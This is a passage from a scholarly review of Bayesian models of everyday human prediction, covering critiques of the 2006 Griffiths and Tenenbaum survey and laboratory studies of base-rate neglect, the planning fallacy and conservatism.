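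Pooling people's answers creates the opposite problem, as it did in the 2009 experiment. When each person holds a different, narrow prior, the group can appear to share a broad, accurate one. A more sophisticated analysis of the pooled answers doesn't prevent this.

### Time on hold and the year 2075

Two of the questions have no true distribution to compare with the answers. For time on hold, Tauber and Steyvers inferred an Erlang prior, whereas a power law had fitted best in the 2006 survey. Unlike the power law, the Erlang prior implies that a caller's expected remaining wait doesn't grow with the time already spent waiting.

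Tauber and Steyvers couldn't say whether the disagreement came from the methods or the participants, but the methods differ enough to account for it. The 2006 analysis used only the five medians and minimised the squared errors. It therefore ignored unusual answers and gave the most weight to the caller who had waited 23 minutes, where the largest errors occur. The later method uses every answer. Under the power law fitted in 2006, a caller who has been on hold for one minute has a 2% chance of waiting more than five minutes in total and a 0.4% chance of waiting more than ten. If a few students gave the natural answer of ten minutes, their answers would count heavily against that power law but barely change the median.

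The prior inferred for lifespans in 2075 resembled the present-day one but had an average of 105 years. If its spread were the same, a man of 60 in 2075 should expect to live to about 102 or 103, compared with 76 under the present-day prior.

The students can't have drawn this prior directly from remembered cases, because 2075 is in the future. They must have adapted what they knew about present lifespans, as they may have done when they used modern monarchs to judge pharaohs. Since every student answered both sets of questions, some may simply have added, say, 25 or 30 years to their answers for the present. The result is good evidence that people can construct a usable prior for an unfamiliar situation, but we can't check the prior's accuracy because there are no records for 2075.

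### Optimal and descriptive models

Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017) distinguish two uses of the same Bayesian formula. An *optimal* model is a standard, so if people's answers differ from it, either people have fallen short or the researcher has misjudged the task. For a *descriptive* model, the researcher infers the prior and the likelihood from people's answers, without claiming that either is correct, and changes the model if it does not fit those answers.

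In the pharaoh example, the optimal model based on historical records fits the students' answers poorly, while a model based on their belief in longer reigns fits well. The second model better describes what the students were thinking, but its good fit can't show that they judged well.

A descriptive model can also fit too easily. A student might predict that every man will live ten more years, a poor rule under which a 20-year-old dies at 30. A Bayesian can make the same predictions by believing that half of men met at 20 die before 30, half of the rest before 40, half of those who remain before 50, and so on. Researchers can construct a suitable prior in the same way for almost any rule whose prediction always rises with the observed figure. If they allow every possible prior and assume that people give the median, a good fit to predictions from single observations shows little more than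 that people predict higher totals from higher figures.

The model is informative only if something restricts the prior. Tauber and Steyvers restricted it to three families, each with few parameters. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used public records, and for pharaohs they used a separate group's estimate of a typical reign. Multiple observations provide another restriction. If someone given a single figure always predicts double that figure, the natural inference is that she has the vague prior with *γ* = 1. With that prior, she should predict only 26% above the largest of three independent figures. If she still doubles the largest, she either isn't combining the observations by Bayes' rule or doesn't regard them as independent. Her second set of answers tests the model because the researcher has already fixed the prior using the first.

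### Measuring one person's prior

Researchers need many more than five answers from a person to infer that person's prior with any confidence. Tauber and Steyvers had applied their approach to individuals in another task, where people tried to remember heights. A Bayesian who remembers a height imperfectly should shift her estimate towards heights that she believes are common, so her errors reveal her prior. They also pointed out that individual estimates matter because, if a group's beliefs about some quantity are wrong, there is no reason to expect its members to share the same mistaken belief.

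Timing experiments offer tighter control. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (2012), people reproduced time intervals drawn from distributions of increasing complexity and received feedback on every trial. The researchers compared many combinations of prior, likelihood and penalty for errors to find the one that best described each person across several conditions. They then reconstructed each person's prior without assuming it belonged to a standard family of distributions.

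The researchers had chosen the distributions themselves, so they knew exactly what each person had experienced. The reconstructed priors were smoothed versions of the true distributions, and reflected their average, their spread and some finer details of their shape. But people made systematic errors with distributions that have two separate peaks, and with kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values.

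This is stronger evidence for individual priors than any of the everyday prediction studies provide. However, the researchers regarded performance with constant feedback as an upper bound. Filmgoers don't get such feedback on their guesses about a film's earnings, so priors about everyday quantities are likely to be rougher. Difficulty with extreme values would matter most for film grosses, because a few blockbusters strongly affect the distribution.

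The durations of everyday activities can also have two peaks. In *How long are real-life events?*, 48 people spent 14 days recording how long their activities lasted. Most kinds of activity had roughly exponential durations, with many short cases and progressively fewer long ones, but some had two peaks. Suppose a kind of meeting lasts either about ten minutes or about an hour, equally often. Someone who knows this should predict a total of an hour for any meeting still going after 20 minutes. Someone who smoothed the two peaks into a single bell curve with the same average and spread would predict about 44 minutes, a length that hardly any of these meetings have.

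## Objections to the choice of priors and to the word "optimal"

Anyone who compares people with a Bayesian model has to choose a task, a prior, a likelihood and a rule for turning the posterior into an answer. Marcus and Davis, a psychologist and a computer scientist at New York University, argued that researchers made these choices too freely to support their claims about the human mind. In their view, researchers mostly reported tasks on which the model did well, and often chose priors and decision rules after seeing people's answers. They also objected that researchers treated "probabilistic" and "optimal" as the same thing.

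### The choice of tasks

Their main example of selective reporting was a study of physical reasoning by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, who showed people computer images of block towers and asked whether each tower would fall. The answers closely matched those of a model that applied Newton's laws to slightly inaccurate estimates of the blocks' positions, and the researchers concluded that people reason with the principles of Newtonian mechanics.

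Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams. One beam had a weight of 3 units 3 units to the left of the pivot, and a weight of 4 units 2 units to the right. The left side goes down, because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2. The model gets this right unless its typical error in judging position exceeds about 1.7 units, which is implausibly large for distances of 2 and 3. Children and many adults often consider only the weights, so they would say that the right side goes down, a mistake no one would expect from the tower results alone.

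They saw a similar contrast in prediction. People extrapolated accurately in the 2006 survey, but in other experiments irrelevant numbers had distorted their estimates. Marcus and Davis wanted researchers to study both kinds of result together instead of moving to a new domain after each success. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did report the poor match for pharaohs and explain why they dropped marriages. But they picked the nine quantities themselves, so the survey can't show how well people would do on quantities chosen at random.

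### The choice of priors and decision rules

Modellers can take their probabilities from real-world frequencies, participants' own judgements or a mathematical formula, and Marcus and Davis saw no principle for choosing among these. The 2006 survey used all three. Most of its priors came from public records. For the question about pharaohs, the prior that finally fitted the answers came from the judgements of 35 undergraduates. For time on hold, the researchers used a power law and adjusted its exponent to fit the answers.

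The decision rule can matter as much as the prior. In a study of communication by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, listeners saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, were told that a speaker had called one of them "blue", and bet on which one the speaker meant. Frank and Goodman's model assumed that speakers usually, but not always, choose the more specific word, and that listeners divide their money in proportion to the probabilities. It predicted that a listener with $100 would put $43 on the blue square and $57 on the blue circle, close to what people did.

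Marcus and Davis then changed only the decision rules, so that speakers always use the most specific word and listeners put all their money on the likeliest object. A speaker who meant the circle would say "circle", so a listener who hears "blue" should bet all $100 on the square. These rules are better by the standards of decision theory, but they fit people's bets badly.

Researchers have also changed the decision rule they assume people use, from the posterior median in the 2006 survey to sampling from the posterior in later work. This doesn't affect the survey's results, because a large group's median answer is the same under either rule. Using the posterior mean, however, would raise the film forecasts by more than half, and the question didn't tell students how their errors would be scored, so either the median or the mean could be optimal.

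### Favourite lines of poetry

In the poem question, students imagined that a friend had read out her favourite line. The model treated this line as a random pick, but people do not choose their favourites at random. Marcus and Davis examined Life/Lines, the Academy of American Poets' online collection of favourite passages, and found that the passages tend to come from the beginning or end of a poem. People chose last lines about twice as often as first lines.

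An invented example shows how this affects the prediction. Suppose that half of all poems are 14-line sonnets and the other half have 40 lines, and that the friend quotes line 14. If every line in a poem is equally likely to be her favourite, the odds are nearly three to one that the poem is a sonnet. Now suppose there is a one in three chance that her favourite is the last line, and that otherwise every line is equally likely. The odds rise to about 23 to one, because line 14 is the last line of a sonnet but not of a 40-line poem.

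Marcus and Davis replaced the model's random line with the data from Life/Lines. The favourite passages were typically four lines long, so they assumed that the friend picks a passage and then names a random line within it. They calculated the median length of the poems that would produce each line number. For line 1, the prediction was 31 lines, because people quoted only the opening of several long poems in the collection. For lines 2 to 11, it was 12 lines. For any line from 12 to 200, it was two lines more than the line number.

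The table compares the number of lines still to come under both models with the students' answers.

| Line quoted | Students | Model using poem lengths and a random line | Model using favourite passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| 67 | 28 | 19 | 2 |

The students' answers differ from the original model's predictions by 3.6 lines on average and from the new model's by 8.6. The original model therefore describes the students better, but this doesn't make their answers optimal. If the new model is the right standard, students who heard a late line should have guessed that the poem was nearly over, but they greatly overestimated how much was left.

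The new model has weaknesses of its own. The rule of adding two lines rests on 50 passages centred beyond line 12, of which 31 (62%) were centred within two lines of the end of the poem. With so few passages, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 75%, and the rule fails if that share is below half. The forecast for line 67 is especially doubtful, because it assumes that a pattern found by pooling poems of many lengths holds for long ones. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that their data were noisy and that the figure for line 1 was probably unreliable.

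They meant to correct the assumption that every line is equally likely to be a favourite, but by using Life/Lines they also changed the collection of poems. The difference between the two models therefore reflects both where favourite lines fall and which poems people like, and the published figures do not separate these effects.

Their objection to the film question is similar and concerns how early in its run a film earns its money. They presented both objections as problems with the prior, but strictly the objections concern the likelihood, which can remain uncertain even when records of poem lengths and film grosses have established the prior.

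### Which cases define the true prior

The Life/Lines calculation raises the question of which poems a prior should describe. The prior could cover every poem ever written, including verses children write at school, or only published poems, or only those a particular person has read. Poem lengths are distributed differently in these groups. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used 1,000 poems from an online collection, which is closest to the second group.

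An accurate forecast needs a prior that describes the population the case comes from. The friend's favourite must be a poem she knows, so the ideal prior would describe the poems that people like her read and enjoy. It would give a famous poem more weight than a forgotten one, because more people might name it, whereas an online collection counts the two equally.

The student has to answer using only the poems she has come across. If her school taught mostly sonnets, she might reasonably expect a poem to have 14 lines. Her prior would be a sensible response to her experience but a poor description of published poetry. "Optimal" could therefore mean that she makes the best use of what she has seen, or that her beliefs match the population from which the friend's poem came. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's claim that people's priors are calibrated to the world requires the second meaning, and someone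 must also specify which part of the world is relevant.

The two film questions show how much freedom the researchers had in choosing a prior. They based the prior for run times only on films that had reached the top ten, but based the prior for grosses on thousands of films, many of which earned very little. Suppose they had used popular films for both, and that all of these had earned at least $10 million. The prediction for a film that has taken $1 million so far would rise from $1.5 million to $15 million. The prediction for one that has taken $40 million would still be $60 million, because only the part of the prior above the observed figure affects the prediction.

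In the 2009 experiment, many people seemed unaware of how many films earn almost nothing. They were wrong about films as a whole, but may have been roughly right about the films that people hear about, and the experimenters began the question by asking them to imagine hearing about a film.

Marcus and Davis warned that a researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the answers may greatly overestimate the fit. They offered no evidence that Griffiths and Tenenbaum had tried several collections of poems or films and kept the one that fit best. But their examples show that a different reasonable choice could have led to a different conclusion, which is a problem even if the researcher chose in good faith.

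### Obeying probability theory and being optimal

Some defenders of Bayesian models appeal to theorems which prove that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability if they meet certain conditions of rationality. Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, accepted the theorems for the sake of argument but thought they were almost no help in deciding which model suits a given task.

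He imagined showing people photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all of them men, to someone who does not know that only men can be priests. She might begin with a 10% chance that all priests are men, a 10% chance that all are women, and the other 80% spread evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs of men, she should think it 60% likely that all priests are men. Next she sees photographs of 11 babies born in Brazil last year, all boys. She should treat each birth as a separate coin toss, so seeing 11 boys should not change what she expects about the other babies.

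Both models obey the laws of probability, but each gives absurd results when applied to the other task. Davis thought that someone who swapped them would be far more irrational than people who break a law of probability in a psychologist's experiment. In everyday prediction, Gott's rule also obeys the laws of probability, yet it predicts that a man of 60 will live to 120.

In *Relevant and Robust* (2015), Goodman, Frank and four colleagues, including Griffiths and Tenenbaum, replied to the criticism of their studies. They pointed out that their work on communication had used the same decision rule throughout. They also complained that the critics had overlooked relevant papers and concentrated on work that was not yet mature. On the word "optimal", they wrote that "an optimal analysis is not *the* optimal analysis".

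In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded the point about communication and gave the researchers "considerable credit" for their consistency. They also admitted not citing everything, but they stood by the rest of their argument. Other Bayesian models, they said, still used various decision rules, sometimes for nearly identical tasks. One study of how people predict the path of a bouncing ball assumed that they pick the most probable answer, while another used two looser rules with four parameters tuned to the data. On the question of immature work, they noted that both Griffiths and Tenenbaum listed the 2006 paper among their key publications.

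The two sides were closer on optimality than their tone suggests. Goodman and colleagues distinguished *an* optimal analysis from *the* optimal one, accepting that a Bayesian answer is optimal only relative to a set of assumptions and that other assumptions may be equally legitimate. Marcus and Davis thought this sidestepped the problem, because a general claim of optimality means very little if each paper uses the word differently. Frank (2013), one of Goodman's co-authors on the reply, had already responded to critics who thought probabilistic models imply a rational or even optimal mind. He preferred to treat the models as a framework for describing cognitive processes at a high level. Marcus and Davis called his view more moderate but said it was an exception.

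These objections count more against the word "optimal" in the 2006 paper's title than against its results. When students predicted a total duration from the time already elapsed, their predictions followed different patterns for pharaohs' reigns and callers' waits, and that finding doesn't depend on whether either pattern was optimal.

### Whether a Bayesian model can fit anything

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (not the Davis who wrote with Marcus) took the charge of flexibility further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and the values attached to outcomes until almost any behaviour looks optimal.

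One of the critics' examples is that moving objects often seem slower when they are hard to see. A Bayesian model explained this with a prior that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the image is poor. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster when they are hard to see. Defenders of the model responded that it could fit this result too, if the prior rose again at high speeds. Another example is that football goalkeepers nearly always jump early when facing a penalty, although they save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes. Researchers called jumping early optimal by assuming that a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal after standing still. The same researchers could also have called waiting optimal if goalkeepers had done that instead.

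Jones and Love had raised a related concern in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They noted that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles without considering how the mind or brain works, and compared this approach with behaviourism. They also observed that theorists rarely test Bayesian models with different assumptions against each other, so a quite different set of assumptions might explain the data equally well. Time on hold is an example, since the prior inferred from the 2006 survey differs from the one Tauber and Steyvers inferred.

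In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) granted that these arguments would be "a necessary corrective" if anyone held the view that Jones and Love described, but denied that anyone did. They said that Bayesian researchers care about mental processes and compare rival models.

The reply to Bowers and Davis is the most relevant to everyday prediction. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues wrote in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* that Bayesian modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. They usually work out the ideal solution to a problem to explain why people behave as they do, and if behaviour closely matches that solution, they have reason to look for a simpler procedure that approximates it. Griffiths and colleagues also distinguished the Bayesian framework from the models built within it. Experiments can refute a particular model but not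 the framework as a whole, just as they cannot refute the germ theory of disease as a whole.

They accepted that such models have many adjustable parts but thought rival models have just as many. Someone who builds a neural network, for instance, chooses its architecture, learning method, starting state and training examples. The choices in a Bayesian model may be easier to notice because the modeller has to state the prior.

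Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, agreed that all models have free parameters and said they had never claimed Bayesian models had more. They also agreed that the real test of a framework is how productive it is. But they doubted that claims of optimality were rare, since so many papers made them in their titles. They suspected that the field would have caused much less excitement if its members had said clearly that their models were only tools.

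Griffiths, Chater and colleagues said the 2006 survey was one of the few studies that do argue for optimality. They agreed with their critics that such an argument requires strong constraints on the model's assumptions, and said the survey met them because its priors came from real records. The two sides largely agreed on how to judge the survey, since Bowers and Davis had said that modellers should fix their priors and likelihoods without regard to the answers they want to explain.

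### A rival rule for lifespans

Bowers and Davis also complained that researchers seldom compare Bayesian models with plausible alternatives. They considered MinK, the model with two remembered cases, a poor alternative because Mozer and colleagues had built it only to show that the 2006 conclusions went too far. They suggested a simpler account of the lifespan answers. Students might know that men live to about 75, give that figure for anyone well below it, and add a few years to the age of anyone above it.

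This rule works very well. If "a few years" means six, its predictions for men of 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96 are 75, 75, 75, 89 and 102. The Bayesian predictions from the bell curve used earlier are about 71, 72, 77, 91 and 101. The two never differ by more than four years, so it would hardly be possible to distinguish them from five median answers. At 18, the simple rule is arguably better.

People who use the rule must still know the average lifespan and that few men live far beyond it, and the same rule would be useless for films. Bowers and Davis quoted Griffiths and Tenenbaum as saying that their results were inconsistent with "non-Bayesian heuristics", but left out the words that follow, "that are insensitive to priors". A rule built around the average lifespan is sensitive to the prior, so the survey does not exclude it. This counts against the idea that students must have had a detailed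 distribution in mind.

### How far the records protect the 2006 survey

Critics of the survey did not mention that Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the same likelihood and the same decision rule for every quantity, so they could not adjust either one to improve a poor fit on a particular question. Together with the records, this largely answers the charge that their model could have fitted anything. It doesn't establish that the model was the correct standard for each question, and the case for that is stronger for some quantities than for others.

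The lifespan predictions are the least open to these objections. A life table counts every death, so there is little dispute about which cases belong in it, although someone could object to including infants. For older men, changing the likelihood or the decision rule shifts the forecast by no more than about two years. The researchers' choices could have done almost nothing to produce a match, though the simple rule above matches nearly as well.

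Film run times are also fairly safe from this objection, because most films last about the same time and any large collection of popular ones would give a similar prior. But the run-time result is weaker. Mozer and colleagues calculated that the model predicted almost none of the small differences between the students' answers.

For terms in the House of Representatives, the researchers had little to choose about the prior except the starting date of their list. The likelihood is less certain, because members who serve for decades are easier to come across than those who leave after one term. Allowing for this would raise the predictions.

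The prior for cake baking times counted each recipe once, though people bake some cakes far more often than others. Its shape is too irregular to have been produced by adjusting one or two parameters, which is some protection against the objection that it was tuned to fit people's predictions. The peaks might still move if the recipes came from a different cookbook.

The objection to the choice of priors is much stronger for poems and films. After line 67 of a poem, the two models predict totals of 86 and 69 lines, and the students said 95. For a film that has taken $40 million, the best forecast could be anything from below $60 million to about $106 million, depending on how people came to hear of it. The records show how common blockbusters are, but they can't be used to choose among these forecasts. The survey shows that students' answers for both quantities were close to those of one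 reasonable model, which isn't enough to call them "optimal".

The records of pharaohs' reigns constrained the model because they allowed it to fail. The model fitted better with a second prior, based on students' estimates of a typical reign, but the researchers sought this prior only after the first had failed. They did not tune it to the predictions in the survey. However, they did not ask students for a typical film gross or poem length, and a similar check there might have spoiled a good match.

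The researchers fitted the prior for time on hold to the students' answers, which is the practice Bowers and Davis objected to, so their objection applies fully to that question.

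## How the findings compare with laboratory evidence of biased judgement

The poem and film questions are hard to score because researchers disagree about the best answers. The most famous experiments on biased judgement, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum were arguing against, mostly avoid this difficulty because their questions supply the numbers needed.

### The taxicab problem

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a hit-and-run accident caused by a cab at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness in the same conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The question is how likely it is that the cab was Blue.

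Suppose that 100 cabs, in the city's proportions, drive past this witness.

| Colour of cab | Number of cabs | Witness says "Blue" | Witness says "Green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Green | 85 | 17 | 68 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 71 |

Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 29 Blue, and 12 of those would be Blue, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or 41%. His testimony nearly triples the initial probability of 15%. The cab is still more likely to be Green, because there are so many Green cabs that he would mistake 17 of them for Blue, more than the 12 Blue cabs he would identify correctly.

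The median and most common answers are usually both 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and would be correct if the city had equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) swapped the colours and found that 36% of people gave exactly this answer and only about 10% came close to 41%. Most of her participants were applicants to the Hebrew University who met the problems in their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try.

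People do understand what the 15% means, since almost everyone answered 15% when Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant beside testimony about this particular cab. To test this, she replaced the witness with a weaker kind of clue. The injured pedestrian had heard an intercom, which 80% of the rarer cabs and 20% of the common ones had. The arithmetic is the same, but the median answer was 48%.

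Tversky and Kahneman changed the base rate instead. In their second version, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. This suggests that Green drivers are careless, which is a reason to suspect that the cab in question was Green. The median answer fell to 60%. In the original version, the percentages describe cabs on the road, so 41% is correct only if both companies' cabs are equally likely to hit someone. The second version doesn't need that assumption, and people still gave too little weight to the base rate.

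Training does not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which researchers told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, almost half said 95%. Only 11 gave the right answer, about 2%.

### Engineers, lawyers and a student called Tom

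Kahneman and Tversky reported the first controlled experiments on base-rate neglect in their 1973 paper. In one, people read short personality sketches and judged the probability that each described an engineer. One group learned that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other learned that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. If the probability for a sketch is 50% in the first pool, it should be about 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

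One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing to help tell an engineer from a lawyer. The median answer was 50% in both groups, though the right answers were 30% and 70%. People did answer 30% and 70% when they had no sketch, so the uninformative sketch had led them to ignore a base rate they would otherwise have used.

The calculation assumes that someone chose the sketches at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argued in *Presentation and Content* that this assumption is crucial to whether people see the task as one of revising a probability. The instructions did mention random choice, but a participant who suspected that the experimenter had picked a typical engineer would have no reason to use the 30%. Similarly, someone who knows that people favour last lines should not treat a friend's favourite line as a random one.

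In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky did not state the base rates. They gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable young man with a taste for science fiction, and asked them to rank nine subjects by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% thought computer science more likely than humanities or education. Another group estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The psychology students' rankings correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with a third group's judgements of how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each field. Yet the psychology students did not trust the kind of personality test behind the sketch, and expected predictions based on such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

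### Predictions that regress too little

In both experiments, people made judgements about categories. The same paper's experiments on numerical prediction are the closest counterpart to everyday prediction, because people estimated a quantity whose distribution they knew well.

A good score on an unreliable test is partly luck, so the best prediction from it is closer to the average than the score itself. Statisticians call this adjustment *regression*, and under the standard linear model its size depends on the correlation between the test and the outcome. If the correlation is 0.3, the best prediction for a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on the test is an outcome only 0.6 standard deviations above average.

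Kahneman and Tversky asked three groups of students to predict the grade averages of ten other students, each from a single percentile score. The first group saw each student's percentile for grade average, so they only had to convert one scale into another. The second group saw scores on a test of "mental concentration", which could change a lot with a person's mood and sleep. The third saw scores on a test of humour, which the instructions described as a poor guide to grades.

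The second group's predictions should have been much closer to the average than the first group's, but they were almost as widely spread, with a standard deviation of 0.87 grade points against 0.91, and they rose almost as steeply with the scores. The humour group's predictions were closer to the average, with a standard deviation of 0.69, but they would have made sense only if the correlation between humour and grades were about 0.7.

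Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board made a similar mistake. They assessed more than 200 candidates and predicted each one's final grade at officer school. They knew that the correlation between their predictions and the results was only 0.2 to 0.4, so their predictions should have been less than half as widely spread as the real grades. But the two distributions were almost identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

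These officers had an accurate prior, because they knew how grades were distributed, but they misused it. They predicted as many outstanding results as there would be, even though they couldn't tell who would achieve them. This shows that a group's answers can match a real distribution even when the individual predictions are poor.

A more charitable explanation is that the officers answered with random draws from the posterior. Such draws would also reproduce the full spread of grades, although the predictions would follow the assessments only loosely. Kahneman and Tversky noted something similar in experiments with many trials and feedback, where people gave varying predictions for the same input and roughly matched the real pattern of outcomes. However, random draws cannot explain the grade experiment, because they would have made the average prediction rise less steeply with an unreliable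 score than with a reliable one.

Students in the 2006 survey had to work out what a figure implied, but they did not have to decide how far to trust it. A man of 60 has certainly lived for 60 years, and a film's takings so far are a matter of record. The 1973 participants went wrong in deciding how far to trust the information they were given.

### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge durations in their own lives. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished while the researchers were keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Students also gave a date for the case where "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished even by then. The predictions were still informative, because students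 who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77).

People who make this error, the *planning fallacy*, believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that similar projects have run late. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work and 7% about past experience. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks.

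Reminding people of the past did not help much by itself. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. Others also described how they might end up finishing this one at their usual time, typically about a day before the deadline.

| Preparation | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error |
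|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days |

Linking the past to the present removed the students' optimism but did not make their individual predictions more accurate, because they now guessed too late about as often as too early.

The bias also depends on whose task it is. When other people predicted how long these students would take, they made more use of past experience and overestimated the time. Most of the 2006 questions were also about other people's outcomes, such as how long a stranger would live or how long somebody else's cake would bake, so the students had no plans of their own to distract them. The one question about the student's own time was about waiting on hold, and the student could do nothing to shorten the wait.

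### Which differences between the tasks matter

The 2006 survey differs from these experiments in several ways at once. The table sets out four of them.

| Task | Source of the prior | Answer | What the researchers scored | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prediction (2006) | Memory | Estimate | Group medians | Mostly high, but low for pharaohs |
| Taxicab | Stated in the question | Probability | Medians and individual answers | Invented city |
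| Engineers and lawyers | Stated in the question | Probability | Group medians and averages | Known jobs, invented pool |
| Tom W. | Memory | Ranking | Average ranks and individual rankings | High |
| Grades from test scores | Memory | Estimate | Group averages and each person's spread | High for grades, low for the tests |
| Own thesis | Memory | Estimate | Group averages and share finished on time | Known kind of work, first thesis |

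People can neglect priors even when they don't meet them as percentages on a page. In the Tom W. problem, students ignored what they already knew about graduate schools. Asking for an estimate instead of a probability is not enough to make people's predictions accurate, since they estimated both grades and thesis dates poorly. Familiarity with the subject is not enough either, since the students who predicted grade averages were close to being experts on them.

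The way researchers score answers can affect how biased people appear. In the taxicab problem most errors go in the same direction, so combining the answers does not cancel them out, and the group's answer is as wrong as a typical individual's. A median can also be close to correct by accident. Bar-Hillel wrote a version about two water pumps, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns. The median answer was 40%, one point from the correct figure, but individual answers were widely scattered and no single strategy was dominant. Across seven problems with the same numbers and different cover stories, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, so a researcher who had used only the pump problem might have concluded that people are good Bayesians.

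None of the four differences can explain the contrast alone. A fifth seems more important, which is whether something in the question suggests an answer without the prior. The witness's 80% does, and so does Tom's resemblance to a programmer or a student's own timetable. Takings of forty million dollars so far don't suggest a total until one thinks about how films usually do. People in the laboratory also used base rates when nothing else suggested an answer. They answered 15% when there was no witness, and when Kahneman and Tversky told people nothing about a student called Don, their rankings of his likely subjects followed the sizes of the fields fairly closely.

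### Counts, percentages and experience

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that the errors came from presenting the information as percentages. They proposed that the mind is adapted to *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases that keep the proportions in which they occur, because people and animals learn by meeting cases one at a time. For example, a doctor in a society without writing might have seen 103 patients with a certain symptom, eight of whom had the disease. She would estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease as 8/103, or about 8%. She needs no separate figure for how common the disease is, because her counts already reflect it.

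They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, including the taxicab problem, each in two of four versions. They counted a response as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's notes or explanation showed Bayesian reasoning.

| Format | Full information | Shortened information |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% Bayesian | 28% Bayesian |
| Natural frequencies | 46% Bayesian | 50% Bayesian |

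The shortened version supplied some of the intermediate results, which helped when the figures were probabilities but made little difference when they were counts. Natural frequencies also helped doctors, 46% of whom reached the Bayesian answer with them in a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999). Other studies have often found lower success rates in both formats, and the Salzburg students had plenty of time, taking about five minutes per problem in the first session.

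In a second experiment, the researchers described the percentages as shares of a population instead of as chances for one person. This did not help, producing 60 Bayesian answers against 66 for the single-person wording. Counts therefore seem to help because they simplify the arithmetic. With counts, the answer to the taxicab problem is 12 divided by 29, whereas with percentages a person has to multiply 15% by 80% and 85% by 20% before dividing.

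Natural frequencies offer one way to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. A student who remembers many films remembers more modest ones than blockbusters, so she can use the prior without knowing that she has one, as the people in MinK do when they recall two cases. The students who thought about Tom W. also had experience of graduate schools, but their memories were not sorted by personality. They would have had to recall people like Tom and check what each one studied, which is much harder than comparing him with a stereotype.

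Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that base rates have more effect when people make repeated judgements with the same base rate, particularly if they learn the outcomes. But experience also produces errors. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, discusses experiments on how people learn which signals predict which outcomes. If one signal appears 24 times and another eight times, and the outcome follows each of them 75% of the time, people tend to rate the more common signal as the better predictor, apparently because they have seen it with the outcome 18 times instead of six. Shavit treats this as a second kind of base-rate neglect, in which people fail to allow for how common the signal is.

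Shavit also shows that the form of the answer can hide an error, so people may appear unbiased only because the task cannot detect the bias. If people see one signal and choose which of two outcomes will follow, the signal's frequency affects both options equally and cancels out. Their choices therefore cannot reveal this second kind of neglect, but their ratings of how well the signal predicts the outcome could.

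### Too much weight on the evidence, or too little

In the 1960s, before anyone had demonstrated base-rate neglect, Ward Edwards and his colleagues found the opposite error. People revised their beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but not far enough, which Edwards called *conservatism*. Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and another contains 30%. Someone picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones, replacing each chip after drawing it. The chance that the chosen bag is the mostly red one is about 97%, but people nearly always give a lower figure in problems like this.

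Someone who says 75% may be staying too close to the initial 50% or underestimating how informative the chips are, and Shavit notes that we can't tell which from the pattern alone. Bar-Hillel thought that conservatism came from the tasks and was not a general property of people's reasoning. She argued that an experimenter could make people look too cautious or too easily swayed by changing how informative the evidence was relative to the base rate.

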